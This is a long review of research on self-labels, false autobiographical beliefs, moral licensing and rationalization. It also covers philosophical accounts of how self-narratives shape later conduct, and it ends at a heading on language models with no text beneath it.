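A label tells people what they are like, so they don't have to infer it. Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, describe a study of fifth graders in which one group heard repeatedly that they were neat and tidy, a second heard that they should be, and a third heard nothing about tidiness. The children who were called tidy improved most, both in not littering and in cleaning up after others. Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, which graphs the data, also includes tests several weeks after the start. It shows that second graders who kept hearing that they were good at math improved more in math than the other groups.

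The adults applied the label to both tidy and untidy children, so for many children it was false at first. If those children then became tidier, the label became accurate, as Strijbos and de Bruin suggest can happen with self-descriptions. But the littering results do not show that the children believed the label. Children who are repeatedly told they are tidy also learn that adults are paying attention to litter, and they hear the label as praise, whereas "you should be tidy" sounds like a reproach. The messages also went to whole classes, where children copy one another, so the study has fewer independent cases than children.

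*Effects of Social Labeling on Giving to Charity* (Kraut, 1973) came closer to the design needed to test self-narratives, because it held the past act fixed and varied what people heard about it. Kraut labeled some donors to a charity as charitable and some people who refused as uncharitable. When a second canvasser came to the door, the donors labeled charitable gave more than unlabeled donors, and the refusers labeled uncharitable gave less than unlabeled refusers. Praise may simply have put people in a giving mood, though, and an insult may have annoyed them.

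#### Voting and being a voter

In a 2011 study, Christopher Bryan, Gregory Walton, Todd Rogers and Carol Dweck gave people an online survey before an election. Half were asked how important it was to them "to be a voter", and the other half how important it was "to vote". The researchers reasoned that the label "voter" sounds like a trait, so people would vote in order to claim it. They then used public records to check who had voted.

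Gerber, Huber and colleagues asked the same ten questions by telephone before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee (*A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, 2016).

| Election | People | Turnout, "be a voter" | Turnout, "vote" |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2008 presidential | 88 | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| New Jersey, 2009 governor | 214 | 89.9% | 79.0% |
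| Three states, 2014 primaries | 4,468 | 30.1% | 31.1% |

The large experiment was consistent with anything from a 2-point advantage for the noun wording to a 4-point disadvantage. Turnout was higher after an ordinary reminder that an election was coming and that many people would vote than after either survey. Mailings typically raise turnout by about half a point, so the original effects of 11 and 14 points look implausible.

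People who heard the noun on the phone gave more positive answers about voting on seven of the ten questions, but the wording did not change whether they voted. If the experiment had measured only their answers, it would have been judged a success.

The two studies differed in size, but the replication also took place during primaries, which attract less interest than the elections Bryan and his colleagues had studied, and used live callers instead of an online form. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019), Bryan and two colleagues argued that researchers make so many choices in designing and analyzing a replication that they can easily produce a false negative. That risk is real, but the evidence here no longer depends on a single attempt. FORRT's replication record, *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, lists a further failed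 replication, from 2017. *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (2020) reports another attempt, designed to be "psychologically authentic", which also found no effect.

### Awards for drawing

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested in 1973 whether a reward can spoil an activity that children already enjoy. They picked preschoolers who liked drawing with felt-tip pens and had them draw for a few minutes. One group knew beforehand that they would get a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Another got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third got nothing. One to two weeks later the pens lay out in the classroom among the other toys, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing:

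- expected award: 8.6 percent
- surprise award: 18.1 percent
- no award: 16.7 percent

Lepper and his colleagues called this overjustification. A child who expected the certificate can look back and conclude that she drew in order to get it. That conclusion would be at least half wrong, since the researchers had chosen children who drew without any award. A surprise award came too late to be a reason for drawing, so it should not change how a child sees herself, and it did not reduce later drawing. The experimenters did not measure what the children concluded, and children of three to five could hardly have put it into words.

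Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments of this kind in 1999. Rewards for taking part reduced the time people later chose to spend on the activity by *d* = 0.40, while praise increased it by 0.33. People's ratings of their own interest fell by only 0.15 after rewards for taking part. If people act differently because their account of themselves has changed, it is odd that the account changed so much less than the conduct, although a rating scale may measure it poorly. Deci and Ryan preferred another explanation, that people lose interest in an activity when a reward makes them feel controlled. Judy Cameron and her colleagues disputed how general the damage is, and found that rewards can increase interest in tasks that people initially find dull.

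### Avatars

Virtual reality lets an experimenter change what people see when they look at themselves. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* (Martin Coesel, Biancardi and Buisine, 2024) describes the first experiments, which Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson published in 2007. Participants looked at their avatar in a virtual mirror and then met a stranger. Those with attractive avatars stood closer and revealed more about themselves. In a second experiment, people took turns proposing how to split a sum of money. People with tall avatars proposed splits more favorable to themselves than people with short avatars did, and people with short avatars were more willing to accept a bad deal. The stranger always saw an avatar of ordinary looks or equal height, so the participants were not responding to different treatment.

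Yee and Bailenson named the Proteus effect after a Greek sea god who could change his shape. In later studies, people walked more slowly after embodying an elderly avatar and did better on a cognitive task after embodying Albert Einstein. The average correlation in meta-analyses is 0.24, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.5.

Yee and Bailenson explained the effect of avatars on behavior with Bem's self-perception theory, which remains the most cited explanation. The theory fits awkwardly because Bem's observer infers an attitude from what a person does in given circumstances, whereas someone who receives a tall avatar has done nothing yet. She also knows that the computer assigned it, so she should discount it as evidence about herself. Martin Coesel and colleagues weigh self-perception against five other explanations. One is priming, in which seeing Einstein merely brings cleverness to mind,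 and which requires no belief about oneself. In 2009 Yee and Bailenson reported that wearing an avatar changed behavior more than watching the same avatar did. This is evidence that priming is not the full explanation, but embodiment and perspective-taking remain possible. In most of this work, behavior is the only evidence that participants' self-image changed.

### An illness that never happened

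Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008), in *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, gave students a false belief about their own childhood and then counted the sandwiches they ate. The steps were:

1. At Maastricht University, 180 students rated how sure they were that various things had happened to them before the age of ten, including getting sick after eating egg salad. They also rated how much they liked different foods.
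2. A week later the experimenter told them that a computer had worked out a profile of their childhood from these answers. For 120 of them the profile included getting sick from egg salad, and they had to elaborate on it. The other 60 got a profile without it.
3. The students filled in the questionnaires again. Then caterers brought in sandwiches with five fillings, supposedly as a thank-you, and an experimenter who did not know who was in which group noted what each student took.
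4. Four months later, a different experimenter invited them to a taste test at another laboratory. They could eat as much as they liked. Of the original students, 153 came, and all of them thought it was a separate study.

Geraerts and colleagues checked with parents and removed five people who may really have been sick from egg salad. Of the 117 left in the suggestion group, 41 became believers, meaning that their confidence in the event rose and they reported a belief or memory of it. Their confidence rose by an average of 3.3 points on the 8-point scale. Only three of them claimed to remember the illness, and the others believed that it had happened. Another 58 were nonbelievers, whose confidence stayed the same or fell.

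On the day of the suggestion, believers and nonbelievers both ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than the control group (*d* = 0.63 and 0.81). Hearing egg salad linked to vomiting was apparently enough to put people off. After four months, only the believers still ate less egg salad than the control group (*d* = 0.66), and they also ate less than the nonbelievers (*d* = 0.44). The groups ate about the same amount of everything else.

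This is the clearest case of a false autobiographical belief affecting conduct. The researchers randomly assigned students to receive the account, checked that it was false, measured who believed it and recorded what the students actually ate in a setting they did not connect with it. The studies of labels, awards and avatars each lack at least one of these features.

The egg salad experiment still has a gap, because chance decided who heard the suggestion but not who believed it. People who already slightly disliked egg salad may have found the story easier to accept, and would have eaten less anyway. Two results suggest that this is not the full explanation. Believers ate about as much egg salad as nonbelievers on the first day, which would be surprising if they had already strongly disliked it. The published effect sizes also allow a rough comparison at four months between the controls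 and everyone in the suggestion group, except a few people who were neither believers nor nonbelievers. The difference is about *d* = 0.4, with a *p*-value of around .03. That comparison rests largely on random assignment, but it is modest evidence for a result that is relied on so heavily.

#### Belief or memory

Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*, pooled eight experiments of this kind with 1,369 people, including the egg-salad study. Telling people they had been sick on a food, or had loved it the first time, changed how much they said they liked it only to the extent that it changed what they believed about their past. People who believed the event had happened but did not remember it changed as much as those who remembered it. The total effect of the suggestion on liking was small, with a *d* of about 0.12, compared with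 roughly 0.4 for eating four months later. The smaller experiment behind the eating figure may well have overestimated its effect, but the pooled analysis could not test this because it did not cover eating.

Wang, Otgaar and colleagues (2019), in *The Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Beliefs on Food Preferences*, tried to separate the effects of belief and memory. They suggested to people that egg salad had once made them ill and guided them through imagining it. They then told half of those who "remembered" the illness that the researchers had made it up, and 17 of these 33 people stopped believing in it. Across the whole experiment, people who believed in the illness liked egg salad less (*d* = 0.58), and having a vivid memory of it made no difference. Belief did not significantly change how willing people were to order egg salad in a restaurant. People had again largely sorted themselves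 into believers and nonbelievers.

The evidence about memory is mixed. In an earlier peach yogurt experiment by Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues, people who reported a false memory ate less, but those with only a false belief did not. Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022), in *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, argue that a memory can keep influencing people after they stop believing it. The beliefs are also often weaker than the word suggests. *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, a systematic review, notes that people's confidence rarely passes the middle of the scale, so many may have become less sure that the event didn't happen without coming to think that it did.

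Even at its strongest, the egg-salad result supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to. "Egg salad once made me sick" is a belief about egg salad as well as about one's own past, and it gives anyone a good reason to take the cheese sandwich. It is more like the kettle shopper learning that well-made appliances last than her deciding that she is a person who cares about quality. The students had a false account of an event, while the foot-in-the-door experiments concern a false account of a motive. The evidence that false accounts of motives change conduct is much weaker.

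### Acting for the sake of one's self-image

Economists have tried to explain why self-image affects conduct. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec proposed that people value an act both for its results and for what they learn about themselves by doing it. They called the second kind of value diagnostic utility, and the general idea is known as self-signaling. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed related models in the 2000s, which assume that people remember what they did better than why they did it. A past act can then serve as evidence of character even when the person acted because of pressure or payment.

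In a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky, students held an arm in painfully cold water before and after exercise. In between, the researchers told some of them that tolerating the water for longer after exercise was a sign of a healthy heart, and told others that tolerating it for less time was. Most students shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy, even though doing so couldn't improve their hearts, and only nine of the 38 admitted trying to.

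Suppose someone asks a woman to help at a food drive. In a simplified form, she agrees if this is above zero:

*u* − *c* + λ × [P(G | agree) − P(G | refuse)]

Here *u* is the pleasure of helping, *c* is the cost in time and trouble, and λ is how much she cares about being a generous person. P(G | agree) is the probability she would give to being generous if she agreed, and P(G | refuse) is the same if she refused. Say that the cost exceeds the pleasure by 3 and that λ is 10. Say also that she thinks generous people agree to such requests 80 percent of the time and others 40 percent. Bayes' rule gives the rest, depending on what she thought of herself beforehand:

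| Her estimate that she is generous | If she agrees | If she refuses | Gain in self-image from agreeing | Does she help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 3.6% | 1.5 | No |
| 50% | 66.7% | 25.0% | 4.2 | Yes |
| 95% | 97.4% | 86.4% | 1.1 | No |

Suppose a woman is asked for help and is unsure whether she is generous. If she puts the chance at 50 percent, she helps because her choice will affect what she believes about herself. At 10 percent, agreeing would not persuade her that she is generous. At 95 percent, refusing would barely change her opinion of herself, because she could blame a busy week. A petition or a compliment therefore makes her more helpful if it raises her estimate from 10 toward 50 percent, and less helpful if it raises it from 50 to 95 percent. Her decision is the same whether or not the estimate is correct.

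The formula treats *u* as fixed, which is a simplification. A woman who is sure she is generous may also expect to enjoy the food drive more, as Bem's man presumably expects to enjoy his next slice of brown bread. That would push toward consistency at every level, so the formula alone can't predict which effect will be stronger.

### When a good self-image permits worse conduct

In the last two rows of that table, a woman becomes surer of her generosity and stops helping, a change psychologists call moral licensing. The most relevant experiment is a 2009 one by Sonya Sachdeva, Rumen Iliev and Douglas Medin, because they varied the stories people told about themselves. They asked 46 students to write a short story about themselves. One group had to use words like "caring" and "generous", another had to use words like "greedy" and "mean", and a third had to use neutral words. The students could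 then pledge up to $10 to a charity. The average pledge was $1.07 after the flattering story, $2.71 after the neutral one and $5.30 after the unflattering one.

Irene Blanken and colleagues later tried three times to replicate work from that paper and found no such effect. In 2015 Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg pooled 91 licensing studies with more than 7,000 people and estimated an average effect of *d* = 0.31, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott reanalyzed the evidence in 2019 using two methods of correcting for missing negative results. One method gave an estimate of 0.18 and the other −0.05, so the true effect may be small or absent.

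A later meta-analysis by Amanda Rotella and colleagues suggests a reason for the confusion. Licensing was much larger when other people could observe what participants did, and there was little of it in private, where only self-image could be at stake. Much of the effect may therefore depend on people's reputation with others rather than their good opinion of themselves.

Researchers have proposed several conditions that determine whether a good deed leads to more good conduct (consistency) or less (licensing). Paul Conway and Johanna Peetz found that people who recalled a good deed abstractly, as a sign of their character, went on to behave well, while people who recalled its concrete details felt free to behave less well. Ayelet Gneezy and colleagues argued that a good deed leads to further good conduct only if it was costly, because only a sacrifice is convincing evidence of one's character.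 Ayelet Fishbach and Ravi Dhar's work on goals suggests that people continue if they see an act as a commitment to a goal and ease off if they see it as progress. In all three accounts, the effect of a past act depends on how the person interprets it, as a self-narrative theory would predict. But the average size of the licensing effect is in doubt, and each account was first based on a few fairly small experiments.

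In experiments that Daniel Effron, Dale Miller and Benoît Monin published in 2012, white participants who could point to a racist option they had passed up in an earlier task showed less concern about racial bias and more often favored whites in decisions about jobs and money. In a separate experiment, the researchers made some participants worry that they might be racist. These participants remembered more racist options in the earlier task than it had offered, and so credited themselves with refusing options that never existed. The researchers did not show that people who misremember their own restraint then act worse because of it.

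## Philosophical accounts of self-narratives that regulate action

Psychologists have mostly tested whether a person's account of herself changes what she does, while philosophers have paid more attention to why it would. If the kettle shopper was wrong about her reasons for buying the kettle, it is odd that her mistake should influence her when she buys a toaster. She may be acting to make her story true, she may have learned something from it, or she may feel bound by what she told her friend. The story may also have no effect.

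### The self as a character in a story

Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares a person's self to an object's center of gravity. A chair's center of gravity has no mass or color and is not one of the chair's atoms, but it helps predict when a tilting chair will fall. Dennett thinks people posit selves for a similar purpose, because complicated human behavior is easier to follow if one supposes a single character behind it.

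The character in a self-narrative does not need a real self as its author. To show this, Dennett imagines an unconscious computer that writes novels, one of which begins "Call me Gilbert". He then gives the computer wheels and a television camera, and the novel starts to match what happens to the robot. If someone hits the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert soon gets hit with a bat in the story. When the robot gets stuck in a closet, it calls for help, and it later sends a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Readers need the character of Gilbert to make sense of the robot, even though nothing inside it is Gilbert.

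Dennett accepts Gazzaniga's conclusion from the split-brain experiments that a normal mind is a bundle of partly separate systems that do not share all their information. He thinks people fit what these systems do into one story as well as they can, with the self as its main character. In his view, people are "all, at times, confabulators" who pay little attention to whether the story is true.

Dennett also thinks that some questions about a person's past have no answer until someone asks them. John Updike wrote several novels about a man called Rabbit Angstrom. If readers asked what Rabbit had been like as a young basketball player, Updike could write another novel about it, but he would be inventing the answer. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the shopper cared about quality before her friend asked. Her reply would then help to settle what kind of person she is. Dennett adds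 that nobody can undo the parts of the past that are already settled, such as the shelf's effect on her choice.

Dennett calls the self a fiction but does not mean that it is unreal. *Artifactual selves* (Dennett, 2016) compares it to the Equator and to dollars, which are abstractions and not illusions.

In Gilbert's example, the story follows events and doesn't need to affect them. The philosopher David Velleman thinks that Dennett's own cases require a story that does affect them. One case is Sybil, a patient who was supposed to have many personalities. Dennett suggests that she and her therapist invented most of them together, and that she then lived as these characters. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, points out that such patients reportedly change their walk, handwriting and pursuits along with their story. If separate systems controlled speech and movement, and the story were only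 a commentary, a patient could tell one character's story while walking like another. Sybil's case is unreliable, since the journalist Debbie Nathan later presented evidence that much of it was made up, but Velleman's argument doesn't depend on it.

### How a stated intention can make itself true

Velleman develops the argument in "The Self as Narrator", an essay first published in 2005. A robot that can report being stuck in a closet, he says, could also announce that it is going into the closet and ask people not to lock the door. It would then need to go in, or they would look for it in the wrong place. His argument runs as follows:

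1. Someone who tells a story about his own life tries to keep the two in agreement.
2. He can do this by changing the story to fit what he has done, or by doing what the story says.
3. When several actions are open to him, he can therefore announce any one of them and make the announcement true by acting on it.
4. He picks the action that makes most sense given his motives and circumstances, and this is what it is to act for a reason.
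5. So he has a central controller after all, namely the part of him that tells the story.

His everyday example is a man pottering around his office at the end of the day who says "I'm going home" before he has started to leave. He says it because saying it will get him to leave.

To see when this works, suppose the man is drawn both to going home and to having a drink with colleagues, and that his wish to do what he has said adds 1 (an invented number) to the pull of whichever option he announces.

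| Pull of home / pull of a drink | He says "I'm going home" | He says "I'm going for a drink" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5.5 | Goes home (6 against 5.5) | Goes for a drink (6.5 against 5) |
| 5 / 8 | Goes for a drink (8 against 6) | Goes for a drink (9 against 5) |
| 8 / 5 | Goes home (9 against 5) | Goes home (8 against 6) |

In the first row, he would have gone for a drink if he had said nothing, but he goes home because he said he would. Either announcement would have been true. What he does depends partly on what he says, so he could not have found out which one to make by examining his motives more closely. In the second row, "I'm going home" turns out false, which Velleman counts as weakness of will. In the third row, only "I'm going home" can be true.

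He can therefore call a person's story both invented and factual. The man makes up his part, but it is the part of someone who does things because he has said he will, and he really is such a person.

The argument applies to only part of what the kettle shopper said. Her later actions can make it true that she cares about quality, but not that she bought the kettle for its quality. If a cheap toaster and a better one attract her about equally, her earlier remark may be enough to make her buy the better one.

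Velleman also applies the idea to feelings. Someone who takes her pounding heart for anger tends to act angrily, partly because calm behavior would not fit her view of herself. The evidence he cites has not replicated well. In a 1962 experiment, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline and led them to interpret the effects as euphoria or annoyance, but two teams that repeated parts of it in 1979 did not get the same results. Velleman also cites a 1987 study by Greenwald and others, in which asking people to predict whether they would vote seemed to make them more likely to vote. In 2003, Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich repeated it with more people and found no effect.

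People can also act to fit unflattering stories about themselves. The psychologist Prescott Lecky, whose *Self-Consistency* appeared in 1945, described an intelligent student who stays bad at spelling despite years of extra lessons. In Lecky's account, the student once accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller, and he now misspells words to remain consistent with that view of himself. Lecky thought that the same motive for consistency keeps an honest person from stealing. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated the case, since many things make people spell badly. But he would like to believe that this motive is one of the causes.

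### Learning from reasons one never had

In Velleman's theory, a person acts on her story because she wants the two to match. The psychologist Fiery Cushman proposes that people benefit from stories about their past acts because the stories contain information. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses "rationalization" for a process in which someone acts, works out the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and then adopts them. He argues for its usefulness in four steps:

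1. Instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do without any reasoning.
2. Natural selection, reward and cultural evolution have shaped these influences, so on average they lead people to do sensible things.
3. People cannot reason with an instinct directly, but they can see what it made them do.
4. If they ask what would have made the act worth doing, and believe the answer, they gain knowledge that they can use elsewhere.

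In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain kinds of seafood, most of which are toxic. A woman may avoid them only because everyone does. If she concludes that she avoids them because they are dangerous, she is wrong about her motive but right that the seafood is dangerous. Knowing this, she can work out that she should not feed it to her baby or to someone who is ill, which she could not have inferred from the taboo alone.

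Cushman describes the inference with Bayes' rule. Here *a* is the act, *b* the beliefs and *d* the desires:

P(*d*, *b* | *a*) ∝ P(*a* | *d*, *b*) × P(*d*, *b*)

Suppose a woman who knows nothing about snakes jumps back from one by instinct. Using invented numbers, say she starts out thinking it 20 percent likely that snakes are dangerous. She assumes she would jump back 90 percent of the time if she thought they were dangerous, and 10 percent of the time if she didn't. After the jump, her estimate rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69 percent. Cushman's own example, the idea that snakes shoot crossbows, would explain the jump equally well, but it was close to impossible at the start and remains so.

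The 90 and 10 percent figures apply to someone who acts on her beliefs, but the woman acted on instinct, so her calculation rests on a false assumption. Her answer is still good, because instinct makes people jump back from dangerous things more often than from harmless ones. Computer scientists use a similar inference, called inverse reinforcement learning, to program machines to work out a person's goals from her actions.

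This argument does little to justify the kettle shopper's reasoning. No process of selection has made the spot nearest the door a sign of a good kettle. If she concludes from her purchase that well-made kettles are worth the money, she may be right, but only by luck. Cushman expects people to ignore an act that is obviously a mistake, such as jumping away from a rubber snake. The shopper can't ignore her purchase in this way, because she doesn't know that the kettle's position influenced her choice.

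#### Objections and replies

In a commentary on Cushman's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Stephen and Jonathan Weinberg argued that modern life is full of decisions for which neither evolution nor experience has prepared anyone. A worker might save little for retirement because his older colleagues do, without knowing that he is copying them, and then find a good reason for saving so little. But the older colleagues may have more generous pensions, and he would be more likely to notice this difference if he knew he was copying them. The Weinbergs added that someone who looks only for sensible reasons will never discover that a bias was responsible.

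Thomas, Sarnecka and the philosopher Kyle Stanford objected that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. Samantha Berthelette and Christopher Kalbach doubted that rationalization could extract any information from habits, because a person who habitually turns on the light already knows what the switch does. Cushman answered that some habits form through reward alone, and a person may never have noticed, or may have forgotten, what made the action rewarding.

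Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier thought that rationalization mainly protects people's reputations. They cited research in which people rationalize less when they have acted in private, and a study by Itamar Simonson in which people who had to justify their choices were more influenced by logically irrelevant factors and chose what they thought others would criticize least. In another study, having to give reasons made people in Hong Kong more likely to choose a compromise option and people in the United States less likely. If the purpose of rationalization were to extract good information, it is hard to see why it should depend so much on the audience.

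Cushman replied that there are two kinds of rationalization. Self-serving rationalization makes people look good, often at the expense of the truth, while what he calls self-benefitting rationalization improves their reasoning. He had not meant to deny the first kind, and he thinks both may use the same mechanism. This is reasonable, but it makes his theory harder to test, because researchers who find that rationalization doesn't improve people's reasoning may have been studying the self-serving kind.

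Another objection, made by Stafford in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, was that the effects are tiny. Cushman conceded that in the blind-choice experiment with vacation destinations, the false belief about a choice changed ratings by only 0.06 points on a 6-point scale. He replied that people should learn little from such choices because experimenters deliberately make them random, so they contain no information. Someone in a travel agency with a real but unexplained attraction to Greece might learn much more from their choice.

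If randomized choices are the wrong place to look for useful rationalization, as Cushman replies, then they can't show that it exists, which weakens his own evidence. He also relied on Brehm's method, where stable preferences can produce the same results. The reply fits poorly with the card trick too, in which people learned a good deal from a choice that the experimenter had swapped. Cushman accepts that nobody yet knows how often useful rationalization occurs.

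Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues, including Dennett, accepted in *The rationale of rationalization* (2020) that rationalization is a useful fiction but questioned how much of it is fictional. An animal that avoids snakes already behaves as if it believed they were dangerous. When a person puts such a pattern in her own behavior into words, it becomes an explicit opinion that can then influence what she does. On this reading, her story describes the pattern correctly even though it is wrong about what went on inside her.

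### Self-descriptions as commitments

Altay and Mercier also had to explain why people act on their rationalizations, since a story told only to impress others need not affect the person who tells it. They argue that nobody would be impressed by a reason that the speaker drops the next day. When the shopper tells her friend that she values quality, she implies that she shares her friend's values, that these values explain her purchase, and that she will keep following them. If she then buys shoddy goods, her reputation suffers.

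Victoria McGeer gives commitment a larger role, as part of having a mind that others can understand. In *Mind-making practices* (2015), she compares learning to describe minds with learning chess. A beginner must learn to regulate her own play by the rules before she can see what other players are trying to do. If an opponent makes a senseless move, she assumes that one of them has made a mistake they need to correct, rather than looking for a new set of rules that would explain the move.

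McGeer thinks everyday talk about beliefs and desires works in the same way. People learn which actions go with which attitudes, and they try to act accordingly. So when the shopper says that she cares about quality, she is making up her mind and accepting that people may hold her to it, rather than reporting what she found by looking inward. If her conduct doesn't match what she said, she can correct the mismatch by changing her conduct. In an earlier paper, McGeer calls this kind of self-knowledge "maker's knowledge". This view explains why hypocrisy makes people angry. If they described attitudes only to predict behavior, they would simply revise their opinion of the hypocrite.

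Strijbos and de Bruin apply this view to confabulation, so they judge a self-description partly by whether the speaker lives up to it. If a person gives a poor account of her choice but then sticks to the attitude she claimed, she loses less of her authority about herself than someone who gives the same account and forgets it.

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki thinks that acting in line with self-narratives helps people work together, and he describes concepts of belief and desire as tools that make people better thinkers and easier for others to predict. *Mental Agency as Self-Regulation* (de Bruin, Jongepier and Strijbos, 2015) describes this process as often indirect, unconscious and dependent on other people, so a person need not decide to live up to her words. If she has said she likes Japanese steel, for example, a friend may help by giving her a book about it for her birthday.

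Commitment can't be the whole explanation, however. To repair a gap between her words and her conduct, a person first has to notice it, which takes some accurate knowledge of what she has been doing. For this reason, Peters, in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, seems right to treat shaping minds and detecting what is in them as complementary.

#### Acting well on a mistaken account

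In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), John Doris asks what people's errors about their own reasons mean for the idea that they direct their own lives. He describes a common philosophical view on which people exercise agency by reflecting accurately on their reasons and acting on the result. If that view is right, the evidence on confabulation is alarming, because people can rarely rule out that something they would never accept as a reason, such as an item's position on a shelf, caused their behavior.

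Doris concludes that agency doesn't require accurate self-knowledge. In his view, a person acts as an agent when her behavior expresses her values. She works out what those values are, and keeps to them, largely by explaining herself to others and responding to what they say. These explanations can help her do this even when they are wrong about what caused her behavior. For example, a man might say he gave up smoking for his daughter when the deciding factor was a price rise. If he does value his daughter's happiness, the story may help him refuse the next cigarette.

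But the example does not show that the story affects the man's choice. He may refuse because he loves his daughter, and he would have done so without ever telling the story. Doris gives a good reason to think that a false story need not stop someone from being an agent, but experiments are needed to find out whether it helps.

### Doubts about what the story controls

Peter Carruthers doubts that people have the kind of control over their actions that they seem to have. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people use the same mental faculty to understand other minds and their own. To understand herself, a person can use only what she perceives, such as her behavior, her situation, her bodily feelings, and the words and images in her head. She has no direct access to her judgments and decisions, so she has to interpret herself as she would someone else. She does this so quickly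 that it feels like direct knowledge. Carruthers takes confabulation as evidence, since people who invent reasons can't tell that they are inventing them.

A decision ought to settle what a person will do. Carruthers would say that when the man in the office silently tells himself "I'm going home," the sentence doesn't settle it, because he first has to take it as a decision and then want to do what he has decided. These further steps happen outside his awareness, so what he experiences as deciding is one of several causes of what he does. The sentence can still make him go home. Velleman relies on much the same wish to act as one has said one will, so he and Carruthers disagree more about whether to call this the man's own decision than about what happens.

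In *Against Narrativity* (2004), Galen Strawson rejects two claims that philosophers often conflate: that people naturally see their lives as stories, and that they ought to. He says that some people, himself included, have little sense that their present self existed in the distant past or will exist in the distant future. They remember their past but don't treat it as a story about who they are, and he thinks they can live good lives. He also warns that retelling one's past tends to change one's account of it, so people who do this often may understand themselves less well.

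This affects Velleman less than one might expect, because his narrator does not need a life story. Velleman says that people tell themselves many small, unconnected stories, about things as minor as eating a meal or answering the phone. Strawson's answer to this kind of argument is that if planning the steps of making coffee counts as narrative, the claim that everyone lives by narrative is true but trivial. The shopper's "I'm someone who cares about quality" is more than a plan for the afternoon and much less than an autobiography, and Strawson gives no reason to think that people like himself never say such things or act on them.

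On the most skeptical view, a self-narrative is only a by-product and does not guide later action. Altay and Mercier compare the self-narrator to a press secretary who has to defend decisions she did not make, and on their view the organization then has to stick to what she said. A skeptic can accept the comparison but deny that her statements constrain the organization. A milder version of skepticism follows naturally from Blackwood's position in *Expressivism, self-knowledge, and rational agency*, which draws on Wittgenstein. On that position, a sincere "I like this one" expresses the liking itself, much as a smile does. The statement need not influence later choices, because the liking can explain both the statement and the choices, as a standing taste did in the earlier example of a common cause.

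### When only the account changes

These views agree about most everyday cases, because people's stories about themselves usually match their conduct. The views disagree about cases where an experimenter changes only the account a person accepts.

| View | What happens to later conduct | When the effect should be strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | It may follow the new account, if the person acts the part | He gives no rule |
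| Velleman | It shifts toward the new account | When her motives are nearly balanced |
| Cushman | She gains new beliefs or desires and acts on them, even in private | When the act seems to contain information |
| McGeer, Zawidzki, Strijbos and de Bruin | She tries to live up to the new account | When others can hold her to it |
| Doris | It may shift even if the account is false | When the account expresses something she values |
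| Carruthers | It shifts only through further unconscious steps | When she thinks she has committed herself and wants to follow through |
| Strawson | It depends on the person | In people who see their lives as stories |
| By-product | It stays the same | Never |

Strandberg and colleagues' experiment, in which they reversed people's answers to political questions, counts against the strongest form of the by-product view, though most of the change in people's opinions did not depend on whether they gave reasons.

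Velleman's theory fits the finding that false accounts work best on mild preferences, because his narrator can decide between motives only when they are closely balanced. But Bem's theory and common sense predict the same finding. The research on moral licensing fits the commitment view, since the presence of an audience seemed to matter a great deal. The egg-salad study fits Cushman's account best, because nobody was holding the students to anything when they ate less egg salad, although their false belief was about an event and not a motive.

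A better test would have some people explain a swapped choice to a listener and others write the same explanation and then shred it. Everyone would later choose in private. If the explanation works as a public commitment, it should have less effect on those who shredded theirs. If it works as Cushman thinks, it should affect both groups and also carry over to advice. A woman who has learned that well-made kettles are worth the money should tell her brother to buy one, but she has less reason to if she is only living up to "I'm someone who cares about quality."

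### Whether a useful false account is still a fault

Even if the shopper's remark leads her to buy better things and she is glad of it, Bortolotti would say that it is still faulty as an explanation, because she had no good grounds for it. It may also lead her to other badly grounded beliefs. For example, a person who says she chose a pair of stockings for their brightness may come to believe that they are brighter than the others, and tell her friends so.

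But Bortolotti thinks the explanation also does the shopper some good. It helps her see herself as a competent person whose choices fit together, which may encourage her to keep making considered choices. She can also share it with others, who may question it. Bortolotti argues that the shopper has no better explanation available, because she does not know that the shelf affected her choice or that she is missing anything. She calls beliefs of this kind "epistemically innocent" when they bring real benefits for a person's knowledge or reasoning that no better belief could have given her at the time. The term comes from the law, where someone who has done harm may still have a defense.

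This is a sensible middle position, but the defense gets weaker as a person learns how often people are wrong about their reasons. Someone who has read about the stockings may still be unable to say what made her choose a kettle, but she can say, "I think it was the quality, but I may just have taken the nearest one." In a sense she could always have given that answer, but now that she knows about such errors, it is hard to say that she had no alternative.

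A false account may also become accurate without doing any good. Lecky's student becomes a poor speller by acting in line with that description. The Weinbergs' worker, who thinks he has good reasons for saving so little, loses the chance to find his mistake because his explanation keeps him from questioning how little he saves.

A false account of one's own choice may also harm someone else. In a 2005 experiment by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, participants evaluated a man and a woman applying to be police chief. They rated formal education as more important for the job when the man had it than when the woman did, which gave them a reason to prefer him. Those most confident of their own objectivity showed the most bias. The bias disappeared when participants had to commit to the criteria before they knew which applicant was the man.

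## Whether language models follow their own earlier statements

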